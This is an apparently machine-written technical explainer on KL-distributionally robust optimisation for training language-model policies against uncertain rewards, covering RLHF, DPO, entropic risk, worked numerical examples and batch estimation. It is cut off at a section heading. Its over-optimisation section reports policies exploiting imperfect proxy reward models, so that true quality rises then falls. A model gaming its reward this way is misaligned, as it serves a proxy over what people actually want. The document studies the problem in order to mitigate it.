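# KL-distributionally robust optimisation for training policies under uncertain rewards

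## Why a policy may be trained against a worst case

KL-distributionally robust optimisation (KL-DRO) is a method for making decisions when the relevant probabilities are only estimates. Ordinary stochastic optimisation picks the decision with the lowest expected loss under one probability distribution. KL-DRO picks the decision whose worst-case expected loss is lowest, considering every distribution within a fixed Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the original, where KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The method developed in operations research, control theory and economics. Machine-learning researchers now use it to train policies, because the objective a policy is trained on is nearly always an estimate of something else.

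### Training on an estimated objective

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, the action is a whole response y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y after x. A reward r(x,y) is a number that scores the response, where higher is better. A loss ℓ is a reward with its sign reversed. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase its average reward.

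Nobody can write down a formula for "a helpful answer", so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes three steps: fine-tune a model on good example answers, train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then run reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a prompt x with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

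The reinforcement-learning step maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β D(π‖π_ref),

where the reference policy π_ref is the model before this step, D is the KL divergence and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away. The penalty is there to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The best policy has a closed form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

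Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, runs that formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. So one can fit the policy straight to pairs of a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, by minimising

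−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

This needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. But the policy itself now contains the reward estimate, which still comes from a finite set of noisy comparisons.

### Over-optimisation

The standard measurement of how optimising against an imperfect reward model harms a policy comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of data points required, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, on which they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They found that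 the gold score after reinforcement learning follows d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

The KL penalty did little for them. At any given divergence the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty amounted to stopping the training early. (They add that this finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters.)

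The gold score fell rather than merely levelling off, which simple noise in the proxy would not explain. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise, and the gold score were also Gaussian, each extra point of proxy score would still raise the gold score by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points on average. A fall requires another kind of error, such as one that is larger on the responses that optimisation favours. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the reference policy writes three responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and true acceptabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes acceptability with a spurious feature and ranks the rare third response highest. It still correlates positively with quality on the reference policy's own output, so a test on ordinary outputs would find little wrong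 with it. As β decreases in the closed-form policy, average acceptability first rises from 0.743 because of that correlation, then falls to 0.4 as nearly all the probability moves to the third response.

Later work has found the same pattern well beyond the original setup. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and runs with a loose penalty often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a language model that grades answers against a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues used such a reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model on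 medical questions. A stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score dropped 22 points from its peak.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) examines a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33 between steps 15 and 45 as the proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01 at that point, so a small divergence does not guarantee safety. The sample is small, but the model's accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions also fell, by 0.43 over the whole run.

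The hump is not inevitable, because the damage from optimising a proxy depends on how its errors relate to what optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every response by the same constant. This proxy still ranks all the responses correctly, so optimising it does no damage.

Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model true rewards as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ_r. They prove that no policy can gain more than σ_r √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}) over the reference policy, where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and noiseless labels, a curve in √log M fitted the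 best achievable gold reward with an R² of at least 0.97. These experiments selected among sampled responses and did not train a policy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. The reward estimate will therefore stay imperfect for any affordable amount of data, so it makes sense to ask how to optimise a policy while allowing for its errors.

### Known odds and unknown odds

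Economists distinguish risk, where the outcome is uncertain but the odds are known, from ambiguity, where the odds are uncertain too. The distinction goes back at least to Keynes and Knight in 1921, and Daniel Ellsberg made it famous in 1961 with a thought experiment about two urns (retold in Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's 2024 survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*). One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls. The other holds red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on. No single estimate of the second urn's proportions can justify this, because if red is less likely than a half, blue is more likely. Gilboa and Schmeidler's max-min expected utility (1989) does justify it, because the decision-maker considers a set of distributions and values each bet by its expected utility under the one that is worst for that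 bet.

In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent add misspecification to the categories of risk and ambiguity. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which of several models is right, while misspecification is the possibility that all of them are slightly wrong. Guarding against misspecification requires protection against models that are statistically close to a trusted one, and a KL ball provides it.

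RLHF involves both risk, where the probabilities are known, and ambiguity, where they are not. Sampling a response involves risk, because the policy specifies the probability of each response. There is ambiguity about whether a high score from the reward model reflects a good response.

### The KL ball and the min-max problem

Call the best available estimate of the uncertain distribution the nominal distribution, P, and the adversary's replacement Q. The KL divergence between them is

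D(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)],

the average under Q of the log-ratio of the two probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when Q and P agree, and infinite if Q allows something that P rules out. It is not symmetric, and swapping the arguments gives a different set of distributions. The KL ball of radius ρ is the set of all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, and it is one kind of ambiguity set, the general name for the distributions open to the adversary. For a decision x and an uncertain quantity Z, KL-DRO solves

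min over x of { max over Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(x,Z)] }.

With rewards in place of losses the signs flip: the policy maximises and the adversary minimises.

Ellsberg's second urn shows the effect of the radius ρ. Suppose a bet pays $10 on red and P is half red, half blue, so the bet is worth $5 under P. A split of 40% red and 60% blue has a divergence of 0.020 nats from P, so with ρ = 0.02 the adversary can lower the share of red to about 40%, which makes the bet worth about $4. A bet on blue is also worth about $4, because the adversary can lower the share of blue instead. A person who trusts P would refuse a sure $4.50 in place of either bet, but a person who values bets by their worst case within the KL ball would take it. At ρ = log 2, about 0.69 nats, the adversary can remove all the red balls, and the bet on red is worth nothing.

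Changing the radius ρ therefore moves the problem between two older methods. When ρ = 0, the ball contains only P and the problem is ordinary stochastic optimisation. When the ball contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, the problem is classical robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst outcome regardless of its probability. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) makes the same point about ambiguity sets in general.

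The best argument for training a policy against a worst case, even when nobody thinks the environment is adversarial, seems to be that pessimism helps offset a selection bias. Among many candidate decisions, the one with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose estimate is too high. Operations researchers call this the optimizer's curse, and over-optimisation looks like a severe case of it. Training worsens the bias by moving the policy toward responses on which the reward model has to extrapolate.

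Training against a worst case can also make a policy too pessimistic. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) tested standard worst-case training with a distance other than KL. Gold reward peaked at 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, without worst-case training. The result does not concern KL balls, but excessive pessimism is a risk with any ambiguity set.

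### Four things the adversary may change

The min-max problem leaves open what Z is. In policy training there are four main choices.

1. Reward scores. For one prompt and one response, P is a distribution over plausible scores, for instance the scores from several reward models, and the adversary shifts weight toward the low ones. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take this route. It guards against responses that look good only because some estimates of them are too high. The adversary's price per nat, written τ from here on, does a different job from the policy's β. Hahami and colleagues say so themselves, although they set the two equal for simplicity.

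2. Training examples. P is the empirical distribution of the data, and the adversary puts more weight on examples with a high loss. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) draws a KL ball over pieces of the training data in this way. The protection is against a shift in the mix, such as a kind of prompt that is rare in training and common in use.

3. Transitions. In a Markov decision process, the usual formal model of reinforcement learning, P gives the probability of each next state after an action. An adversary here guards against a simulator or a set of logs that misdescribes how the world responds. For a language model writing a single reply there is nothing to guard against, since the next state is just the text so far plus the new token.

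4. The reward function faced by a regularised policy. Here the adversary alters r itself, at a price that depends on the reference policy. A formula for KL divergence due to Donsker and Varadhan (1983) lets one rewrite the RLHF penalty as the effect of such an adversary. So any run with β above zero is already robust to certain changes of reward, whether or not anyone intended it.

Training against each of these adversaries protects the policy from a different kind of error, but not from the others. Reweighting the training examples does not correct a bias that every annotator shares. Marking down uncertain scores does not help when all the reward models agree on a type of prompt and are all wrong. A robot controller that copes with any plausible friction can still exploit a badly chosen reward. Readers therefore learn little from the label "KL-robust" unless they also know what P is.

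### Where the method came from

Most histories of the idea begin with Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In control engineering, Petersen describes robustness as a system's ability to perform adequately despite variations in the machinery and errors in the model of it, and uses a bound on relative entropy (another name for KL divergence) to describe those errors. Economists took up the idea around 2000. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) described economies in which households and policy makers know that their models are approximations. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) connected games against an entropy-constrained adversary to Gilboa and Schmeidler's max-min utility.

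Most early ambiguity sets in operations research fixed a few moments of the distribution, as Scarf had done. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets included many implausible candidates. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013) instead included every distribution within a given divergence of a nominal one, with KL as one option, but they worked with finitely many outcomes. Hu and Hong, in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extended the KL case to continuous and unbounded quantities. They acknowledged that they had no practical rule for choosing the radius when the distribution is continuous, and that if the loss has a heavy right tail under P, the worst case is infinite however small the radius. Their main result reduces the computation enough to make the method practical for training policies. They showed that the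 adversary's search over infinitely many distributions has an exact solution, built from the logarithm of an average of exponentials, and that for convex losses the whole min-max problem becomes a single convex minimisation.

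## From a KL ball to the log of an exponential average

Hu and Hong solve the inner half of the min-max problem, in which the adversary looks for the distribution Q in the KL ball with the highest expected loss for a fixed decision. Because the decision is fixed, the loss ℓ is a random quantity. The solution does not depend on how the loss varies with the decision, so it is exact even when the decision is a neural network with billions of parameters.

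### The derivation

A search over all possible distributions looks hopeless, so Hu and Hong change the variable. They describe Q by the likelihood ratio L = Q/P, the factor by which the adversary raises or lowers the probability of each outcome. Averages under Q then become averages under P:

E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[Lℓ] and D(Q‖P) = E_P[L log L].

The adversary now maximises E_P[Lℓ] over nonnegative L, subject to E_P[L] = 1 and E_P[L log L] ≤ ρ. The objective is linear in L, and the KL ball is convex because z log z is convex. This makes the problem convex, and Lagrange multipliers work well for convex problems.

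The next step replaces the cap on divergence with a price. The adversary may choose any Q, but pays τ for each nat of divergence beyond ρ and gets τ back for each nat left unused. The adversary's payoff, the Lagrangian, is

E_P[Lℓ] − τ(E_P[L log L] − ρ).

Hold τ fixed and maximise over L. With a multiplier λ for the constraint E_P[L] = 1, setting the derivative to zero at each outcome gives

ℓ − τ(log L + 1) + λ = 0.

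So log L equals ℓ/τ plus a constant, and the constant has to make E_P[L] equal 1. The adversary's best choice is therefore

L* = exp(ℓ/τ) / E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)].

This reweighting is called exponential tilting. If one outcome's loss is τ higher than another's, tilting multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e, about 2.7. When τ is high, the adversary's distribution stays close to P, and when τ is low, it puts nearly all the probability on the largest losses.

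It remains to substitute L* back. Its logarithm is ℓ/τ − log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)], so the divergence E_P[L* log L*] equals E_P[L*ℓ]/τ − log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)]. In the Lagrangian the two E_P[L*ℓ] terms cancel, which leaves τρ + τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)]. Minimising over the price gives the main formula:

sup over Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ] = inf over τ > 0 of { τρ + τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] }.

A search over infinitely many distributions has become a search over one positive number. For rewards, put ℓ = −r and flip the signs:

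inf over Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[r] = sup over τ > 0 of { −τ log E_P[exp(−r/τ)] − τρ }.

### Why the two sides are equal

Swapping a cap for a price does not always preserve the answer, so the equality needs a proof. Half of it follows from an identity. Write Q_τ for the tilted distribution at temperature τ. Then for any Q with finite divergence from P,

E_Q[ℓ] − τD(Q‖P) = τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] − τD(Q‖Q_τ).

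A divergence is never negative, so the left side is at most τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)], and it reaches that value only when Q = Q_τ. For a Q inside the ball, D(Q‖P) is at most ρ, so E_Q[ℓ] is at most τρ + τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)]. Every τ therefore gives a valid upper bound on the worst case.

The other half is to find a τ whose bound is tight. The derivative of the bound with respect to τ is ρ − D(Q_τ‖P). Where it is zero, the tilted distribution Q_τ lies on the boundary of the ball, and its expected loss equals the bound. So in the ordinary case, one finds this τ by lowering it until D(Q_τ‖P) reaches ρ.

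In some cases the derivative is never zero, so a general proof has to work differently. Kuhn and colleagues give one that assumes only that the radius is positive and the expected loss under P is not minus infinity. They treat the worst-case loss as a function of the radius. This function is concave, so it has a supporting line at every point inside its domain. The slope of that line is the τ that makes the two sides equal, so τ is roughly the extra expected loss that the adversary would gain from one more nat of radius.

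Training a policy also requires the gradient of the worst-case loss. *A splitting proximal method in portfolio optimization with entropic value-at-risk* (2026) shows that the derivative of the worst-case loss with respect to the losses is the adversary's likelihood ratio, L*. A gradient step on the worst-case loss is therefore an ordinary gradient step with each outcome weighted by L*, and there is no need to differentiate through the adversary's search.

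### A fixed radius or a fixed price

If we fix the radius ρ, we have to solve for τ. Finance researchers call the resulting worst-case loss the entropic value at risk, which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2011. If we fix τ instead, we don't have to solve for it, and we can drop the constant τρ. This leaves the entropic risk, τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)], which is the highest value of E_Q[ℓ] − τD(Q‖P) over all Q. Hahami and colleagues use its reward version, −τ log E_P[exp(−r/τ)], as their pessimistic effective reward.

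The name "entropic value at risk" comes from a second derivation, which involves no adversary. The ordinary value at risk at level α is the threshold that the loss exceeds with probability α. By Chernoff's inequality, the probability under P that ℓ is at least t is at most E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] exp(−t/τ) for any τ > 0. Setting this bound equal to α and solving for t gives t = τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] + τ log(1/α). The smallest such t over all τ is the worst-case expected loss over a KL ball of radius ρ = log(1/α), the same radius that appears in Delbaen's *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (2015). This worst-case expected loss is therefore also an upper bound on the value at risk under P. A level of 5% corresponds to a radius of about 3.0 nats, and a radius of 0.5 nats to a level of about 61%.

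The limit is not tight. By the formulas in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017), the value at risk of a normal loss at the 5% level is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. The conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst 5% of losses, is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the entropic value at risk is 2.45. However, the entropic measure takes account of the whole distribution. In the paper's example, lowering every loss below the 5% threshold by some large amount reduces the entropic value at risk but leaves the other two measures unchanged.

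Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, point out an older interpretation of entropic risk as the certainty equivalent of a gamble for a person with exponential utility. Such a person trusts P completely but dislikes risk. Someone who is neutral about risk but worries that P is wrong, and penalises the adversary τ per nat, would make all the same choices, because for a fixed τ aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity lead to the same objective.

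If every loss doubles, the worst-case expected loss over a KL ball of fixed radius ρ also doubles. Entropic risk doubles only if the KL penalty coefficient τ doubles too, because τ has the same units as the loss. Anyone who rescales a reward model's scores therefore has to rescale τ by the same factor, but can leave ρ unchanged.

They also differ on sums. Föllmer and Knispel consider n independent, identically distributed risks and ask how much caution adds to the average cost per risk. With a fixed penalty per nat, the addition is the same however large n is, because the adversary can distort each risk as much as it would a single one. With a single ball of radius ρ around the joint distribution, the adversary has to spread ρ nats over all n risks, so the addition shrinks, roughly as σ√(2ρ/n), where σ is the standard deviation of one risk. A ball of fixed radius around the joint distribution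 of many independent reward errors therefore protects less against each error as their number grows.

For a single overall objective, the choice between fixing the radius ρ and fixing the KL penalty τ matters less than this suggests. *Portfolio Construction with Gaussian Mixture Returns and Exponential Utility via Convex Optimization* (2022) observes that minimising the entropic value at risk amounts to choosing a particular degree of risk aversion, which depends on the level α, so the best decision for a given radius is also the best decision for some penalty. This equivalence does not carry over when each response has its own adversary, as in the approach of Hahami and colleagues, because a common τ then implies a different ρ for each response, and vice versa.

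### Normal rewards

The difference is easiest to see when the reward of a response has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Tilting by exp(−r/τ) shifts the mean down to μ − σ²/τ and leaves the variance alone. The divergence between the shifted distribution and the original is σ²/(2τ²), for which the adversary pays σ²/(2τ). Adding this payment to the shifted mean gives the penalised value,

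μ − σ²/(2τ).

For a ball, set the divergence σ²/(2τ²) equal to ρ. This gives τ = σ/√(2ρ), and the shifted mean becomes

μ − σ√(2ρ).

So a KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, while a KL ball subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. The table shows the amount subtracted in each case.

| Standard deviation of the reward | Fixed price, τ = 1 | Fixed radius, ρ = 0.5 |
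| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |

Compared with fixing ρ, fixing τ deducts less for small uncertainties and more for large ones, which can change which response scores higher. Suppose one response has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and another has mean 1.4 and standard deviation 1. At τ = 1, the second response scores higher, 0.9 against 0.875. At ρ = 0.5, the first scores higher, 0.5 against 0.4. Fixing τ also makes the score more sensitive to errors in σ, since an estimate that is double the true value makes the deduction four times too large.

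Few other distributions give such simple answers. In *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions*, Mishura, Ralchenko and colleagues (2024) use the Lambert function (the inverse of z·exp(z)) to derive exact formulas for several others, including the Poisson, gamma and Laplace distributions. At a radius of 0.5 nats, their gamma formula gives a worst-case mean of about 2.36 for an exponentially distributed loss with mean 1, compared with 2 for a normal loss with the same mean and standard deviation. The exponential loss has the higher worst-case mean because it has a longer tail of high losses, which the adversary can make more likely.

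### The cumulant expansion and the two limits

A series expansion shows how the shape of the distribution matters in general. The logarithm of E_P[exp(tr)], as a function of t, has a power series whose coefficients define the cumulants of the reward. The first cumulant is the mean μ and the second is the variance σ². The third, κ₃, measures skewness, and the fourth, κ₄, measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution. Setting t = −1/τ gives the expansion that Hahami and colleagues use:

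−τ log E_P[exp(−r/τ)] = μ − σ²/(2τ) + κ₃/(6τ²) − κ₄/(24τ³) + …

For a normal reward, every term after the variance term is zero. A reward with a long tail of low scores has a negative κ₃, so its deduction is larger than the variance term alone. At high τ the later terms are small, so any two distributions with the same mean and variance get nearly the same value. The same is true for small balls, where the deduction is close to σ√(2ρ) whatever the distribution's shape.

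As τ goes to infinity, the penalised value approaches the mean. As τ goes to zero, it approaches the worst outcome that P allows. The ball has the same two limits, but it can reach the worst outcome at a finite radius. If P gives the worst outcome probability p, then moving all the probability onto it costs −log p nats. From that radius on, the adversary simply does so, and a larger ball changes nothing. (Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, prove this as one of several special cases in which the usual tilted solution breaks down.)

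### Ten reward models and one response

Hahami and colleagues illustrate their formula with an ensemble of ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect response a high score and two a low one. Call the response A, and let the high score be +1 and the low score −1. The nominal distribution P then has probability 0.8 on +1 and 0.2 on −1, so the mean score is 0.6.

Take τ = 1. The average of exp(−r) is 0.8 × 0.368 + 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.838, and minus its logarithm is 0.18. This is the penalised value of response A. The two dissenting models contribute 0.544 of the 0.838, so their weight in the tilted distribution is 0.65, up from 0.2. The mean score under that distribution is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30. Its divergence from P is

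0.65 log(0.65/0.2) + 0.35 log(0.35/0.8) ≈ 0.47 nats.

A ball of radius 0.47 therefore leads to the same tilted distribution, but gives response A a value of −0.30 instead of 0.18. The gap of 0.47 is the adversary's divergence penalty, which is included in the penalised value but not in the ball's. The ball's formula gives −0.54 at τ = 2 and −0.47 at τ = 0.5. Both are valid lower bounds on the worst-case mean but are looser than −0.30, which confirms that τ = 1 is the right temperature for this radius.

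| τ | Weight on the two dissenters | Matching radius ρ (nats) | Worst-case mean in that ball | Penalised value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ∞ | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.47 | −0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.27 | −0.86 | −0.23 |
| 0 (limit) | 1.00 | 1.61 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

If all ten models score another response at 0.5, the adversary cannot change its value by reweighting them, so the value is 0.5 for every τ and every ρ. This response has a lower mean score than response A, but a higher robust value when τ ≤ 2.

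Once ρ reaches log 5, about 1.61 nats, the worst-case mean of response A is −1, because the two dissenters hold a fifth of the probability. With a single dissenter out of ten, the threshold would be log 10, about 2.30 nats. The same radius can therefore be more or less conservative depending on the size of the ensemble. In an ensemble of five models, a radius of 1.61 always amounts to taking the lowest score.

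Response A also shows how accurate the first two terms of the cumulant expansion are. Its variance is 0.64, so at τ = 1 they give 0.6 − 0.32 = 0.28, which is too high because the scores have a low tail that the variance does not capture. At τ = 0.1 they give −2.6, which is too low. The exact value is −0.84, and no model in the ensemble scored the response below −1.

### When the worst case is infinite

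The construction requires the average E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] to be finite for at least one positive τ, which is Hu and Hong's tail condition. The condition holds for bounded or normally distributed losses, because the probability of a loss above t falls at least exponentially fast as t grows. It fails for heavier tails, such as power laws, and the worst-case expected loss is then infinite for every positive radius.

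A simple strategy for the adversary shows why even a tiny ball can contain such bad distributions. The adversary moves a small probability ε from P onto the event that the loss exceeds some high threshold t. If that event has probability p under P, the divergence is at most ε log(1/p), so choosing ε = ρ/log(1/p) stays within the ball. The expected loss then rises by at least ε times the distance from the old mean to t, or about ρt/log(1/p). This gain levels off if the loss has an exponential tail, because log(1/p) then grows in proportion to t, but it has no limit under a power law, where log(1/p) grows only like log t.

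Suppose p = 1/t³ and ρ = 0.01. With a threshold of t = 1,000, the adversary can move a probability of about 0.0005, which adds about 0.5 to the expected loss. With a threshold of a million, it can move only half as much probability, but this adds about 240. KL divergence depends only on how much probability moves and how rare its destination was, not on how large the loss is there.

Breuer and Csiszár work out a boundary case, in which the loss has a finite exponential average at and above some lowest temperature, but not below it. For example, a loss with density proportional to exp(−z)/z⁴ for z above 1 has a lowest temperature of 1. If the radius is large enough, the adversary tilts as far as that temperature and still has nats left over, which it uses to put ever smaller probabilities on ever larger losses. The worst-case value is finite, but no distribution attains it. Hu and Hong's proof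 of equality sets the derivative in τ to zero at the optimum, which fails here. The more general proof by Kuhn and colleagues covers this case, so the formula still gives the right value.

The worst case over a KL ball is finite if the exponential average is finite at some τ, because the minimisation is over all τ > 0. If τ is instead fixed as a penalty coefficient, the average must be finite at that value. For example, an exponentially distributed loss with mean 1 has a finite worst case in every ball, but its entropic risk is infinite for any τ ≤ 1.

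With rewards the signs flip, so the lower tail matters, and E_P[exp(−r/τ)] must be finite. This always holds for a finite ensemble of reward models and for a normal distribution over scores. It also holds for any finite sample, so an estimate from samples can look finite when the true value is infinite. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024), which builds KL ambiguity sets from Bayesian posteriors, notes that the condition holds for many common losses when P is a member of the model family, unlike when P is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages over the uncertain parameters. For example, averaging a normal model over an unknown variance typically gives Student's t distribution, whose tails follow a power law. If a reward model's noise level were treated as uncertain in this way, every response would have a worst case of minus infinity. A heavy upper tail doesn't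 cause this problem, because exp(−r/τ) is tiny when r is large, but it does cause trouble for the KL penalty on the policy, since training pushes the policy toward high scores.

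## Computing the worst case from samples and choosing its size

The formula for the worst case contains an average over P, but during training one has only samples from P, usually a few hundred at a time. One also has to choose the size of the worst case, ρ or τ.

### The training loop

Suppose the adversary reweights training examples. One step of training then goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of n examples and compute their losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ under the current policy.
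2. If the radius ρ is fixed, find the τ that minimises τρ + τ log[(1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/τ)]. If τ is fixed, skip this step.
3. Give each example the weight wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ).
4. Take a gradient step on Σ wᵢℓᵢ, treating the weights as constants.

Step 2 can use bisection to find the τ at which the divergence of the weights from equal weights, Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ), equals ρ, because this divergence falls as τ rises. This works as long as ρ is below log n. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* does this search once per batch of 256 responses. Training took 17% longer than without the adversary, but a variant with a different divergence and no search took 16% longer, so the search itself adds almost no time.

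Here is a batch of eight losses with a mean of 1.0, at two temperatures.

| Loss | Weight at τ = 2 | Weight at τ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.088 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 0.107 | 0.014 |
| 1.0 | 0.113 | 0.017 |
| 1.3 | 0.131 | 0.031 |
| 3.0 | 0.306 | 0.915 |

The effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², measures how many examples the gradient effectively depends on. In this batch of eight, it would be 8 if the weights were equal and 1 if a single example had all the weight. It is 6.1 at τ = 2 and 1.2 at τ = 0.5. At the lower temperature, the gradient step depends almost entirely on one example, so it is noisy, and if that example is mislabelled, the policy learns the wrong label.

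With a fixed radius ρ, the effective sample size of a batch of n examples is at most n·exp(−ρ), because its logarithm cannot exceed the entropy of the weights, log n − ρ. A radius of 3 nats therefore leaves at most 13 effective examples in a batch of 256.

### Why the weights can be treated as constants

Recall that a gradient step on the worst-case loss needs only the loss gradients, weighted by L*, even though the weights themselves depend on the policy's parameters θ. The envelope theorem explains why. The objective at a fixed τ is

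J(θ) = max over Q of { E_Q[ℓ_θ] − τD(Q‖P) }.

A small change in θ affects J directly, through the losses, and indirectly, through the adversary's choice of Q. But Q is already at the maximum, so a small change in Q has no first-order effect, and step 4 computes only the direct effect. The same argument works for a ball of fixed radius, since no small change in Q that stays inside the ball can raise the expected loss to first order.

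At fixed τ, forgetting to hold the weights constant gives the wrong gradient. Automatic differentiation of Σ wᵢℓᵢ then multiplies each weight by 1 + (ℓᵢ − m)/τ, where m is the weighted mean loss. In the batch above at τ = 0.5, m is 2.83 and this factor is negative for every example except the last, so the gradient step would increase the loss on seven of the eight examples. This happens because Σ wᵢℓᵢ omits the adversary's penalty τD(Q‖P). Its value differs from J, and its gradient matches that of J only if the weights stay fixed.

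### What goes wrong in small batches

The batch version of the objective is too low on average. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the expected logarithm of a batch average is at most the logarithm of the true average:

E[ τ log((1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/τ)) ] ≤ τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)].

A fixed radius requires fitting τ to each batch, which lowers the estimate further because the minimisation over τ also fits the noise in the batch.

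The error is worst when the high losses are rare. Suppose 1% of examples have a loss of 5, the rest have a loss of 0, and τ = 1.

| Batch size | Average entropic risk | Average weight on the costly examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.27 | 9% |
| 256 | 0.83 | 53% |
| All of P | 0.91 | 60% |

About nine in ten batches of size 10 contain no hard examples. The adversary can move weight only within a batch, so a batch of easy examples counts as much in training as a batch of hard ones. With very small batches, the policy therefore trains against a much weaker adversary than the chosen τ implies.

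For large n, the shortfall is about τ/(2n) times the variance of the likelihood ratio L*. If the losses are normal with standard deviation σ, this variance is exp(σ²/τ²) − 1, so the shortfall is about 0.9τ/n at τ = σ and 27τ/n at τ = σ/2. At τ = σ/3 the formula gives about 4,000τ/n, which is too large for the approximation to hold at ordinary batch sizes.

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) bounds this bias for two other ambiguity sets, one that caps the likelihood ratio, which gives the conditional value at risk, and one that limits the chi-squared divergence. Both bounds shrink roughly as 1/√n. The paper also tests an estimator that removes nearly all of the bias by occasionally drawing a much larger batch, but its extra variance made it worse in practice than ordinary batches. In the experiments on digits and ImageNet, the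 bias was negligible even with batches of 10. I would not expect that result to carry over to KL problems at low temperatures, because their weights have no fixed cap and can be far more concentrated.

### Methods that use more than one batch

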